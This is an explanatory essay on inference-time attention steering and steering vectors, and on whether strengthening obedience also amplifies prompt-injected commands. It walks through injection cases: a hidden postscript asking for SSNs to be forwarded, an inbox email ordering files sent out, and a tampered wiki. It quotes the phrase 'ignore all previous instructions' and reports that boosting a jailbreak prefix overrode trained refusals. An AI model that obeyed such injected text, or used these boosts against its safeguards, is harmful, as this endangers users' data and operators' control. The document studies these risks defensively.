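# Whose instructions get amplified when inference-time steering strengthens obedience

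## Who gives a language model instructions, and how it reads them

Inference-time steering is a family of methods for changing how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. Whoever runs the model alters some of the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its next word, such as how much weight it gives one passage of the input relative to another. People use these methods to change, for example, a model's tone or how readily it refuses. They also use them to make a model follow instructions more reliably. Obedience amplification is any inference-time change with that aim.

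More reliable obedience would be a clear gain if one trustworthy person wrote everything in the input, but the input of a working product usually mixes text from the company that built it, text from the person using it, and web pages, emails or files that neither of them wrote. An attacker can plant a command in this outside material, and a method that strengthens instructions in general may strengthen the attacker's command too. Whether it does depends on who is entitled to give the model orders and on how much the model's computation reflects that entitlement.

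### One stream, divided by markers

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are units of text about the size of a word or part of a word. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe this sequence as a single continuous stream of rules, questions, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. Special marker tokens divide the stream into messages and give each message a role. System text sets the rules for the conversation, user text comes from the person typing, and assistant text is what the model wrote earlier. Tool text, also called a tool result, is whatever a program returns when the model calls it, such as a search result, a file or the contents of a mailbox.

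According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, the software around the model always sets a message's role, and the model never generates it. The software therefore has a reliable record, called the source label, of which channel supplied each token. The model receives the roles only as marker tokens in the same sequence as the messages, and nothing in the network's structure stops a tool message from shaping the output just as a user message would. Developers have to train models to respect the authority assigned to each role.

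### Principals and channels

A principal is a party whose instructions the model should follow. Most products have two principals, the operator and the user. The operator builds an application on the model and writes its system prompt, which is the text placed ahead of the conversation to set the rules. The company that trained the model also sets fixed limits of its own. A channel is only the route by which text reaches the model.

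An instruction that arrives through a principal's channel usually comes from that principal, but OpenAI describes an exception. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to the team. The article ends with a postscript containing instructions to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger's address. The postscript arrives through the user's channel, but the user did not write it and may not have noticed it. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary, point out the postscript and ask whether the user meant it.

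Operators can also cause the mismatch. They may put plain data into a user message or insert assistant messages that the model never produced. When an outside company calls the model from its own software, the model cannot tell whether a user separate from the operator exists. A role marker is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of who wrote a passage.

### The ranking

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking that settles whose instruction prevails when instructions conflict. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec has these levels, from the highest down:

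| Level | Where its instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec itself, which nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI alone, through the Spec or through system messages |
| Developer | The operator's messages, and defaults the operator can change |
| User | The user's messages, and defaults that a user or operator can change explicitly |
| Guideline | Weak defaults, which context alone can override |
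| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message |

The term "system prompt" can mislead because OpenAI reserves "system" for its own messages. It places what is usually called an operator's system prompt at the developer level.

To apply the ranking, OpenAI also says the model should first gather every instruction in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, and give each one the level of the section or message that contains it. The model should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the letter or evident intent of a higher one, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that looks like a mistake. It should follow the instructions that remain. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator has set the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints and never full solutions. When the pupil tells it to ignore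 all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model should give another hint.

By default, a model should treat a command in tool text, such as a web page, as information about what the text contains, not as a low-ranking instruction. The model therefore shouldn't follow the command merely because no principal has forbidden the action it asks for. An amplification method that finds instructions by their wording will pick out these commands too, even though they don't count as instructions under the ranking.

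OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, puts the guidance under five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking of whose instructions take priority, now belongs to that value, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications inside them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and concluded that the hierarchy was fundamentally unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions.

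Some of the changes affect agents, meaning models that act through tools. Mowshowitz notes that the principle of controlling side effects has moved from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. In the older edition, this principle covered sending emails and deleting files. Manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category; in 2025 OpenAI listed it under misaligned goals. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under new guidance on memory, preferences the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

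All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). This gap between the ranking and what models do is one reason to want amplification.

### Injected commands and borrowed authority

Prompt injection is an attack that tries to make a model obey text that has no authority. Direct injection comes through the user's channel. Ye and colleagues give the example of a user message disguised as a system prompt, or as a record of the model having already complied. Indirect injection comes through a tool result. For example, a web page might contain a fake user command that makes the agent fetching the page send private data to the attacker.

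A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce what it ought to refuse. Jailbreaks overlap with direct injection when the user impersonates a higher role, but many instead argue for the request or disguise it. The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect injection, where a third party outside the conversation writes the command.

Delegated authority is a principal's permission for a model to act on instructions found in outside content. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add a feature to a project, and the agent finds an instruction in the project's README file for contributors to run the tests before every change. The file is a tool result and has no authority of its own, but the programmer plainly expects the agent to follow the instruction. The permission can be explicit or, as in this case, implied by the task. A rule that the model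 never acts on anything in a tool result would defend against indirect injection, but it would also disrupt a good deal of ordinary work.

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI leaves the limits of delegation largely to the model's judgement. The model should ignore tool instructions that have nothing to do with the task and follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state its assumption. The model should also consider where the text came from. An instruction file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

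Even when a user explicitly delegates authority to a source, that authority does not cover every instruction in it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should stop and check with the user. Software that records only where each token came from therefore cannot determine which instructions the user's delegation covers.

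### An agent reads an inbox

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an email agent. As the operator, it instructs the agent in the system prompt never to send mail unless the user asks. A user asks the agent to summarise the inbox. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the text of the unread messages. One of them contains an instruction for the agent to forward the user's files to an outside address.

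The stream now holds the operator's rule, the user's request, the agent's tool call and a long tool result that contains the injected sentence. The agent's next tokens can begin either a summary or a call to the mail tool that would send the files.

The case is easy to decide by the ranking. The operator has forbidden unrequested mail, and the user asked only for a summary. The injected sentence has no authority of its own, and nobody delegated any to it. If the user had written "do whatever my accountant's emails ask" and the sentence had come from the accountant, the agent would have had to weigh a real delegation against the danger of sending files out.

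### From tokens to attention

Most large language models are transformers, which process all the tokens through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running total for a token, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token.

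A layer makes two kinds of update. One processes each token separately, and the other, attention, moves information between tokens. Each layer runs many small copies of attention in parallel, called heads. Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector of token $i$ as it enters a layer (models rescale it first, but that doesn't matter here). A head multiplies $x_i$ by three matrices fixed in training to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query represents what information is relevant to token $i$, the key represents what other tokens' queries can match in token $i$, and the value is the information token $i$ passes to another token that attends to it.

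The head then compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

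$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

For all tokens at once, this is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d})\,V$, with the tokens after each one masked out. A final matrix maps $o_i$ back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream for token $i$.

The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a token whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight. Because the weights add up to one, a token can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. The formula has no term for authority, so a role marker can affect the weights only by changing the vectors. The wording of a passage also changes the vectors, which is how text that merely sounds like a user's can pass for a user's.

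The weight on a span, meaning a continuous run of tokens such as one sentence, is the sum of the weights on its tokens. Suppose that at one head, at the position from which the email agent is about to write its next token, the shares are these:

| Part of the input | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Operator's rule in the system prompt | 0.05 |
| User's request | 0.15 |
| Injected sentence | 0.20 |
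| Other tool text | 0.40 |
| Everything else | 0.20 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The other emails have the largest share mainly because they are long. The injected sentence is short, yet it draws four times the weight of the operator's rule. That alone does not mean the agent will obey it. A share measures how much of a span's value vectors the head carries forward, and the model may use that information to mention a suspicious sentence in the summary. Large models also have hundreds or thousands of heads, and they do not all do the same job.

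Suppose someone applies obedience amplification to this agent because it has been breaking the operator's rule. The change may strengthen the rule, which has a share of 0.05, without strengthening the injected sentence. Or it may strengthen everything that looks like an order, making the agent more likely both to keep the rule and to forward the files, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger. The outcome depends on whether the change strengthens instructions that carry the operator's or user's authority, or any text worded like an order.

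Few people can make such a change, because steering requires reading and altering attention scores or residual-stream vectors while the model runs, or at least working with the full set of next-token scores. A customer who calls a closed model over the internet can only exchange messages with it. If the email company is that sort of customer, it can do little more than reword or repeat its rule. The provider that hosts the model can steer it, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to download, on their own machines.

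The attacker can only supply text. Those who can steer the model also run the software that assembles the stream, so they can keep the source labels and know that the forwarding command came from the mail tool. But each label covers a whole message, so a postscript that the user pasted in without reading carries the user's label.

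## How attention steering strengthens a chosen instruction

The most direct way to strengthen the operator's rule in the email agent is to use attention steering to make the model attend to it more. Whoever runs the model picks a span of text and changes its attention scores, or the keys used to compute them, to give the span more or less weight. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this since 2023. Most reduce to one multiplication, so their effects on the agent's attention can be calculated.

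### The arithmetic of a boost

Suppose a span has a share $p$ of the attention at some head and position. Multiply the weights of its tokens by a factor $c$, leave all other tokens alone, and rescale so that the weights add up to one again. The new share is

$$p' = \frac{c\,p}{1 + (c-1)\,p}$$

The rescaling also divides every share outside the span by $1 + (c-1)p$. Since the weights are exponentials of the scores, multiplying a weight by $c$ is the same as adding $\log c$ to its score before the softmax. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out this equivalence in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* for methods that their inventors describe in one form or the other.

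Boosting one span shrinks the attention on all other text by the same proportion, so the relative weights within that other text don't change. In the email example, the attacker's injected sentence starts with a share of 0.20 and the user's request with 0.15. The injected sentence still gets a third more attention than the request, however strongly anyone boosts the operator's rule. The boost can counter the injected command only by giving the rule more weight.

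### How large the boost is, and in which heads

An early method, PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering), comes from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. It keeps the weights of the marked span $G$ and scales down everything else:

$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & j \in G \\ \alpha\, a_{ij}/C_i & j \notin G \end{cases}$$

Here $C_i$ makes the weights add up to one, and $\alpha$ is 0.01 in the paper. After rescaling, multiplying the weights outside the span by 0.01 has the same effect as multiplying the span's weights by 100. When the span is the operator's rule, its weight stays at 0.05 and the other 0.95 shrinks to 0.0095, so the rule gets 0.05/0.0595, or about 0.84, of the attention.

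A change that large harms performance if it is made in every head. When Zhang and colleagues steered all the heads of LLaMA-7B, the model did worse at producing a requested data format than with no steering. They therefore test the heads first to choose which ones to steer. Using about 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, they steer one head at a time, rank the heads by the results, and keep those near the top of every ranking. They recommend steering 50 to 150 of the model's 1,024 heads. The figure of 0.84 applies only in those heads. In the others, the rule's share of attention stays about the same, apart from the effects of changes in earlier layers.

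Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, do without profiling. Their method, SpotLight, covers all heads and layers but acts only where the span gets too little attention. The person using it sets a target share $\tau$. At each head and position SpotLight measures the current share $p$, and if $p$ is below $\tau$ it adds $\log(\tau/p)$ to the scores of the span's tokens. That makes the factor $c$ equal to $\tau/p$, and the new share is

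$$p' = \frac{\tau}{1 + \tau - p}$$

The span's boosted share of attention always falls slightly short of the target, because the other tokens keep their weights when the span's weights increase. With a target of 0.1, an operator's rule that starts at 0.05 has its weights doubled, and its share rises to 0.1/1.05, or about 0.095. SpotLight changes nothing in a head that already gives the rule a tenth of its attention.

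*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes a still simpler method, InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting). It adds one constant $B$ to the span's scores in every head and layer, whatever share the span already has. With $e^B = 4$ ($B \approx 1.39$), the rule's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and the total from 1 to 1.15, so the rule's share becomes 0.174.

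| Part of the input | No steering | SpotLight, target 0.1 | InstABoost, $e^B = 4$ | PASTA, factor 0.01, in a steered head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's rule | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.174 | 0.840 |
| User's request | 0.15 | 0.143 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| Injected sentence | 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.174 | 0.034 |
| Other tool text | 0.40 | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.067 |
| Everything else | 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.174 | 0.034 |

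InstABoost raises the operator's rule to the same share of the head's attention as the injected sentence. With SpotLight at this target, the injected sentence still gets twice the rule's share. PASTA gives the rule 25 times the injected sentence's share, but leaves only a fortieth of the head's attention for the user's request to summarise the inbox, which the agent still has to carry out.

*The Safety Operator* (2026), which proposes a rival technique, notes that PASTA and InstABoost can only amplify the instructions they cover. SpotLight can limit its boost when attention is already high, but it cannot lower attention to an instruction below its unsteered level.

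### Editing keys before the scores exist

All three formulas are slow because they need access to the attention scores or weights. Current serving software computes attention with routines such as FlashAttention, which are fast because they never write out the full table of weights. Steering the weights therefore requires a slower routine. Zeng and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 2.4-fold, and avoid it by scaling the stored value vectors instead of the weights.

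Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid it by changing the keys. To prepare their method, SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), they run the model on the same passage alone, with a question the passage answers, and with an irrelevant question, and record the key vectors of the same words each time. For each head, they compute how the keys from the neutral setting (the passage alone) vary together with the keys from the relevant one. They then use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into its strongest and weakest directions, to find the directions most tied to relevance. A matrix $P^+$ picks out the part of a key that lies along those directions. A second matrix, $P^-$, comes from the irrelevant setting and uses its weakest directions.

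When the model runs, SEKA edits the key of each marked token:

$$k'_j = k_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g^+ P^+ k_j + g^- P^- k_j\right)$$

$g^+$ and $g^-$ set the strength of the edit. Since a score is the product of a query and a key, the edit adds a term to the score, as InstABoost does. But this term depends on the query and the token, so SEKA has no single factor $c$ to list in the table above. The edit barely affects a head whose query is nearly orthogonal to the relevance directions.

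SEKA edits keys only in heads where the relevant and irrelevant settings produced clearly different keys. These heads are mostly in the middle and late layers. Both the learned directions and this filter matter. With random directions and no filter, Qwen3-4B scored 36.95 on a task of replacing every gendered pronoun, compared with 90.52 without steering and 93.26 with SEKA.

SEKA adds much less delay than PASTA. On prompts of about 4,400 tokens, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to an average of 0.55, while PASTA added 1.03 and nearly doubled peak memory. A variant called AdaSEKA prepares several sets of directions from different kinds of task and blends them according to the query at the last token of the prompt. It added 0.27 seconds.

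### Why a boost helps, and why a large one backfires

Guardieiro and colleagues base their theory of why attention steering works on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that models a transformer layer as a simple logical reasoner. In this framework, the input is a collection of if-then rules. At each step, the model holds a set of facts, attends to the rules whose conditions those facts satisfy, and adds their conclusions to the set. Some rules come from the instruction. Guardieiro and colleagues call the others competing rules, whether they come from the user's question, background text or the model's own output so far.

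Suppose that $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply at some step. The theory gives every applicable rule the same score, so each gets $1/(m+k)$ of the attention. Adding $B$ to the instruction rules raises the total weight from $m+k$ to $m e^B + k$, and a competing rule's share drops to $1/(m e^B + k)$. For a competing rule to erase a true fact, or to insert one that nothing supports, the strength it needs therefore grows by the factor

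$$\frac{m e^B + k}{m + k}$$

If equal numbers of instruction and competing rules apply, a boost of $e^B = 4$ makes such interference 2.5 times harder. If one instruction rule faces 19 competing ones, the factor is only 23/20, or 1.15. That is the number by which InstABoost divided every other share in the email example, and for the same reason: one rule in twenty corresponds to a share of 0.05. So a fourfold boost to a small instruction may buy little protection by this measure. (A competing rule can also interfere by cancelling the conclusion of an instruction rule. There the bound takes another form, because the competing rule has to offset the instruction's own boosted contribution as well.)

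The factor also shrinks as the model generates output. Each step adds at least one more competing rule, so after a hundred steps a single instruction rule with a fourfold boost has a factor of at most about 1.03. This is the least encouraging part of the theory for agents, because they produce long outputs.

How far these results carry over to real models depends on strong assumptions. All applicable rules must have equal scores, and every other rule must score lower by a fixed gap. $B$ must be smaller than that gap, or instruction rules that do not apply would start to compete with rules that do. The rules must fit a simple form of logic in which facts are either true or false. Someone must also have correctly separated the instruction from the rest of the text before the boost begins.

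Guardieiro and colleagues tested the predictions on a small model trained to do this kind of logical inference. They attacked it with text built to make it forget facts or suppress rules, and found that the larger $B$ was, the more times they had to repeat the attack text before it worked. On inputs without an attack, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% as $B$ went from 0 to 2.5. These results support the mechanism in the setting the theory describes, but they are weaker evidence about a language model reading someone's email.

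The same denominator explains why a large boost does harm. The competing rules include text that the model needs for its task, and each rule takes effect only while its weight stays above a threshold. As $B$ grows, so does $m e^B + k$, and at some point the useful text drops below the threshold along with the other competing rules. In the email example, the user's request to summarise the inbox lies outside the boosted span, so an agent with an extreme boost might follow the rule about sending mail perfectly but fail to write a usable summary.

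### Results on instruction-following tests

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Granite 3.1 and Mistral families. They kept the target share at 0.1. One benchmark was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a forbidden word. They first rewrote the prompts to put the instructions in a separate list, which they marked as the span.

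SpotLight improved all seven models. On average, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose from 43% to 51%, compared with 44% for PASTA. With ten instructions per prompt, the average rose from 17% to 23%. In five-turn conversations, accuracy dropped between the first turn and the last by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. This last result matters most to operators, because their rules come at the start of the input and have to hold as the conversation grows.

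The refusal tests more closely resemble a conflict between principals. The researchers wrote a system prompt that listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to any question about them. They then sent it 2,000 harmful requests, many of them disguised, from the WildJailbreak collection. SpotLight raised refusals of any kind by 6.2% on average and refusals in the prescribed words by 9.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, prescribed refusals rose by 28.3%. As a control, the researchers used harmless questions that only sound dangerous. Models answered about 2% more of these on average with SpotLight, though two models answered slightly fewer. With PASTA, two models refused every harmless question. Raising SpotLight's target also increased refusals and reduced answers to harmless questions.

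InstABoost's main test used 15 tasks and one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Guardieiro and colleagues put an instruction in front of each question, for example to answer as if angry or as if seeking power, and measured how often the answer complied:

| Type of task | Instruction, no steering | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (4 tasks) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Emotion (6) | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
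| Jailbreak (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Question answering (2) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Toxicity (1) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

InstABoost did well overall, but SpotLight beat it on emotions, and it brought no gain on question answering. On toxicity, InstABoost scored slightly below the plain instruction. This appears to conflict with the paper's statement that the method never harms performance, though the drop is well within the margin of error. Many of the individual tasks had only about 50 test questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

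Li and colleagues compared SEKA with PASTA on newer models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. In one task, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one that replaces it, and the software marks the new one. Qwen3-14B favored the new fact 38% of the time without steering, 77% with PASTA and 99% with SEKA. Steering adds little when a model already follows the instruction, and it can still do harm. On the instruction to change pronouns, Qwen3-14B scored 98.4 without steering. SEKA added 0.2 points, and PASTA took off more than seven. Gemma3-4B, a much smaller model, went from 41 to 82 with SEKA.

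### What a stronger instruction crowds out

The harm from steering is visible when a test scores task performance separately from instruction-following. In PASTA's first experiments, steering raised the rate at which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced the requested data format from 28.8% to 91.5%. But the rate at which it put the right answer inside that format fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

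In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) later found the effect on a larger scale when they combined school maths problems with a formatting instruction and scored the two separately. SpotLight raised correct formatting from 79.2% to 98.8% but cut correct answers from 82.7% to 38.0%. PASTA cut them to 48.1%. On IFEval, where Venkateswaran and Contractor had seen gains on all seven models, SpotLight lowered the score from 73.5% to 59.7%. A second configuration of each method did much better. With SpotLight's, the IFEval score was 76.3% and 78.7% of the maths answers were correct. The methods can evidently help, but the gains depend on the configuration, and a setting that works on one benchmark may do badly on another.

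Guardieiro and colleagues looked for the same problem with two more measures. They had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance, meaning whether it engaged with the question at all. SpotLight's answers stayed fluent at moderate settings but quickly lost relevance as the target rose. When the model was asked how it defines art and told to sound sad, it gave a sad but relevant answer at a target of 0.2. At 0.4, it only described its sadness and scored 0 for relevance. InstABoost still scored 2 for relevance with the span's weight multiplied by 19, though its fluency dropped from 2 to 1.

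The researchers attribute SpotLight's trouble to its target, and prove within their theory that a high enough target suppresses useful context. The proof assumes that the span's share of attention reaches the target, but under SpotLight's formula it usually falls short. For example, a target of 0.4 would raise the share on the operator's rule from 0.05 to about 0.30. The example about art shows that the danger is real, but it should begin at a somewhat higher target than the theorem implies. The comparison also favours InstABoost a little, because the researchers chose each method's settings for compliance and required a minimum level of fluency but not of relevance.

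Kang and Kim try to prevent the damage by checking every token. Their method, DIRECTER, multiplies the instruction's stored keys and computes the next token both with and without the change. It accepts the steered token only if the unsteered model gave that token at least a set fraction of the probability it gave its most likely token. Otherwise it halves the number of steered layers and tries again, and if nothing passes, it uses the unsteered token. DIRECTER reached 78.8% on IFEval, and on the maths problems it got 99.1% of the formats and 86.9% of the answers right.

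In the email agent, the check can block the boost when the operator needs it most. If the injected sentence has already made the unsteered model almost certain to call the mail tool, a steered choice to continue the summary would look implausible, and DIRECTER would reject it.

### Who chooses the span

Every formula so far takes the span as given. The experiments filled it in quite different ways:

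| Method | Who or what marks the span | What the tests marked |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA | The caller | A final instruction, a new fact, or the first sentence of a biography |
| SpotLight | The caller | A list of instructions, or two supporting facts |
| InstABoost | Position: whatever stands in front of the question | The task instruction |
| SEKA | The caller | The same kinds of text as PASTA, and passages in a long document |
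| AutoPASTA | The model itself | The sentence the model judged most useful |

For the email agent, a caller can easily mark the operator's rule because the source labels show where the system prompt begins and ends. Li and colleagues instead put the marks in the text itself. They place double asterisks around the words to highlight, and their software records the positions and then deletes the asterisks. This is harmless in a benchmark, but if a product searched the whole prompt for such marks, an attacker could get a command in an email boosted by putting asterisks around it.

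A fixed prefix is only as trustworthy as whoever writes it, as InstABoost's jailbreak tasks show. The prefix there told the model to begin with "Sure" and answer even if the answer might be harmful. Without steering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct ignored this instruction every time. With the boost, it complied with 64% of the harmful requests in one collection and 52% in another. The researchers count this as a success for steering, which it technically is, since the model followed the marked instruction. But the boost also overrode refusals that the developer had trained into the model. OpenAI's ranking would let no operator or user lift a root-level prohibition, but the constant $B$ amplifies a prefix that tries to do so in the same way as any other.

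AutoPASTA lets the model choose which text to emphasize. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the model a question and a passage and ask it to copy out the sentence that best supports an answer. A small separate model finds the closest match in the original passage, and PASTA then boosts that sentence while the main model answers. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from more than one paragraph, Llama-3-8B's rate of exactly correct answers rose from 42.6% to 58.1%. Boosting the whole passage gave 54.9%, so most of the gain did not depend on the model's choice.

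No principal wrote those passages, which was fine because the model needed them for facts. In an inbox, the same procedure would boost whichever sentence the model picked as most important, and an attacker can write a sentence to look like that one. A later section covers whether steering would then make the model more likely to obey the injected command.

SpotLight also works on text that carries no authority, such as retrieved documents. In their HotpotQA test, Venkateswaran and Contractor gave the models ten paragraphs per question, two useful and eight distracting, and marked the two supporting facts for emphasis. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 50% to 55% on average across the seven models. The researchers knew from the dataset which sentences to mark, but a product would not have that information for a new web page. The same formula and target of 0.1 that they had used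 for system prompts made the models rely more on retrieved text, just as it had made them refuse more often. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of emphasising unimportant or adversarial spans to future work.

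## How steering vectors and contrastive decoding strengthen obedience

Unlike attention steering, a steering vector doesn't require anyone to mark the text to strengthen, because its builders use other prompts to work out the desired change to the model's internal activations in advance. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice, with and without a given piece of text, and exaggerates the difference that text makes to the next token, without altering the activations.

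### A vector for one instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, wrote pairs of prompts that differ by one instruction. One prompt might ask for facts about Lionel Messi, and the other for the same facts in JSON, a data format that programs can read. They ran a model on both and recorded the residual-stream vector at the last token of each prompt, at a chosen layer. Call these vectors $x_n$ for the plain prompt and $x_n^+$ for the prompt with the instruction. Over $N$ pairs, the average difference $v$ and its direction $u$ are

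$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x_n^+ - x_n\right), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Averaging over many requests removes most of what is particular to Messi and leaves what the instruction added.

A second average sets the strength. Let $\bar z$ be the mean of $x_n^+ \cdot u$, which is how far along the direction $u$ a typical prompt with the instruction lies. For a new token with residual-stream vector $x$, the edit is

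$$x' = x + c\,u, \qquad c = \bar z - x \cdot u$$

Every edited token ends up at $\bar z$. If $\bar z$ is 12, a token at 3 moves by 9. A token at 11, perhaps in a prompt that already asks for JSON, moves by only 1, and a token at 14 moves back by 2. Stolfo and colleagues made the edit in one layer but at every token position, since models tend to drift from an instruction as they write. They chose the layer by testing several on separate prompts, and did not steer for instructions where no layer helped.

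They tested four small models of the time, with up to 9 billion parameters, on 163 formatting prompts from IFEval. When the prompt left out the instruction, the models satisfied it by accident about 10% of the time, and the vector raised this to about 30%. When the prompt contained the instruction, the models followed it 60% to 90% of the time without steering, so the vector alone was a poor substitute for the written instruction it came from. Using both brought a clear gain in two of the four models.

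Steering worked well for instructions that can be followed to varying degrees. With a vector for brevity, Phi-3's answer to a request for a film plot shrank from 324 words without steering to 81 at a strength of 20 and 23 at a strength of 40. Averaging examples into one vector worked badly for instructions whose content changes from prompt to prompt. A vector for "end with this exact sentence" cannot encode the sentence, because every example had a different one.

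Vectors built from instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by subtracting a vector for including the word. The email agent's rule is also a prohibition. If actions behave like words here, a vector built from "never send mail unless the user asks" could push the agent towards sending mail, and the operator would do better to subtract a vector for sending it.

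### What later work changed

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, found that a steering vector built from one wording of an instruction barely worked when the same instruction was worded differently. They therefore expressed each instruction in six ways, including questions and translations into Chinese and German. They also replaced the single vector with a set of features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of tens of thousands. One feature alone hardly steered the model. They kept the 15 features that most often switched on when the instruction was present and added them at the last token, each at its usual strength.

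Editing a single layer may also miss part of the effect. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the place where OLMo-2 models store an instruction. They took the residual-stream vector at the instruction's last token and copied it into a prompt that had the question but no instruction. For example, the question might name an animal, and the missing instruction might ask whether it can fly. The copy moved the right answer up the model's ranking of next tokens, so the model had condensed the instruction before it read the question. Copying two layers at once helped more than the sum of copying each alone:

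$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Here $f$ is the improvement, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors from layers $i$ and $j$. Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied whole activations rather than adding an averaged direction, so their evidence on steering is indirect. But searching one layer at a time, as Stolfo and colleagues did, could miss a pair of layers that work well together.

A third line of work explains some of the damage that steering does to other abilities. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied vectors added to the queries in attention heads. Adding $\lambda r$ to a query changes its score with token $j$ by

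$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A fixed steering vector changes the attention each token gets by an amount that depends on the token's key, so it moves attention between tokens without anyone marking them. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically drew 80% of a head's attention, and steering often reduced their share. Blocking every such shift protected the model's other abilities but removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, therefore removes only the parts of the vector that move attention from these heavily used tokens to the rest. It cut the loss of performance by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

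SKOP protects whatever the model relies on, even if that is text without authority. If the email agent already attends strongly to the injected sentence, SKOP would probably preserve that attention too.

### A vector for compliance in general

A steering vector for JSON output pushes the model towards JSON no matter who asked for it, and even if nobody did. A general compliance vector instead makes the model more likely to follow whatever instructions are in the prompt, so the prompt determines what the model does.

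Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built both kinds of vector for the same three models. For the compliance vector, they took 100 harmless requests and attached two short openings to each, one refusing and one agreeing. They separated the refusing activations from the agreeing ones using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They then reversed the refusal direction to get the compliance vector. They made the JSON vector from 400 prompts, using Stolfo and colleagues' formula.

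| Model | Valid JSON, before and after the JSON vector | Harmless requests refused, before and after the compliance vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 69% → 81% | 18% → 1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63% → 69% | 2% → 0% |
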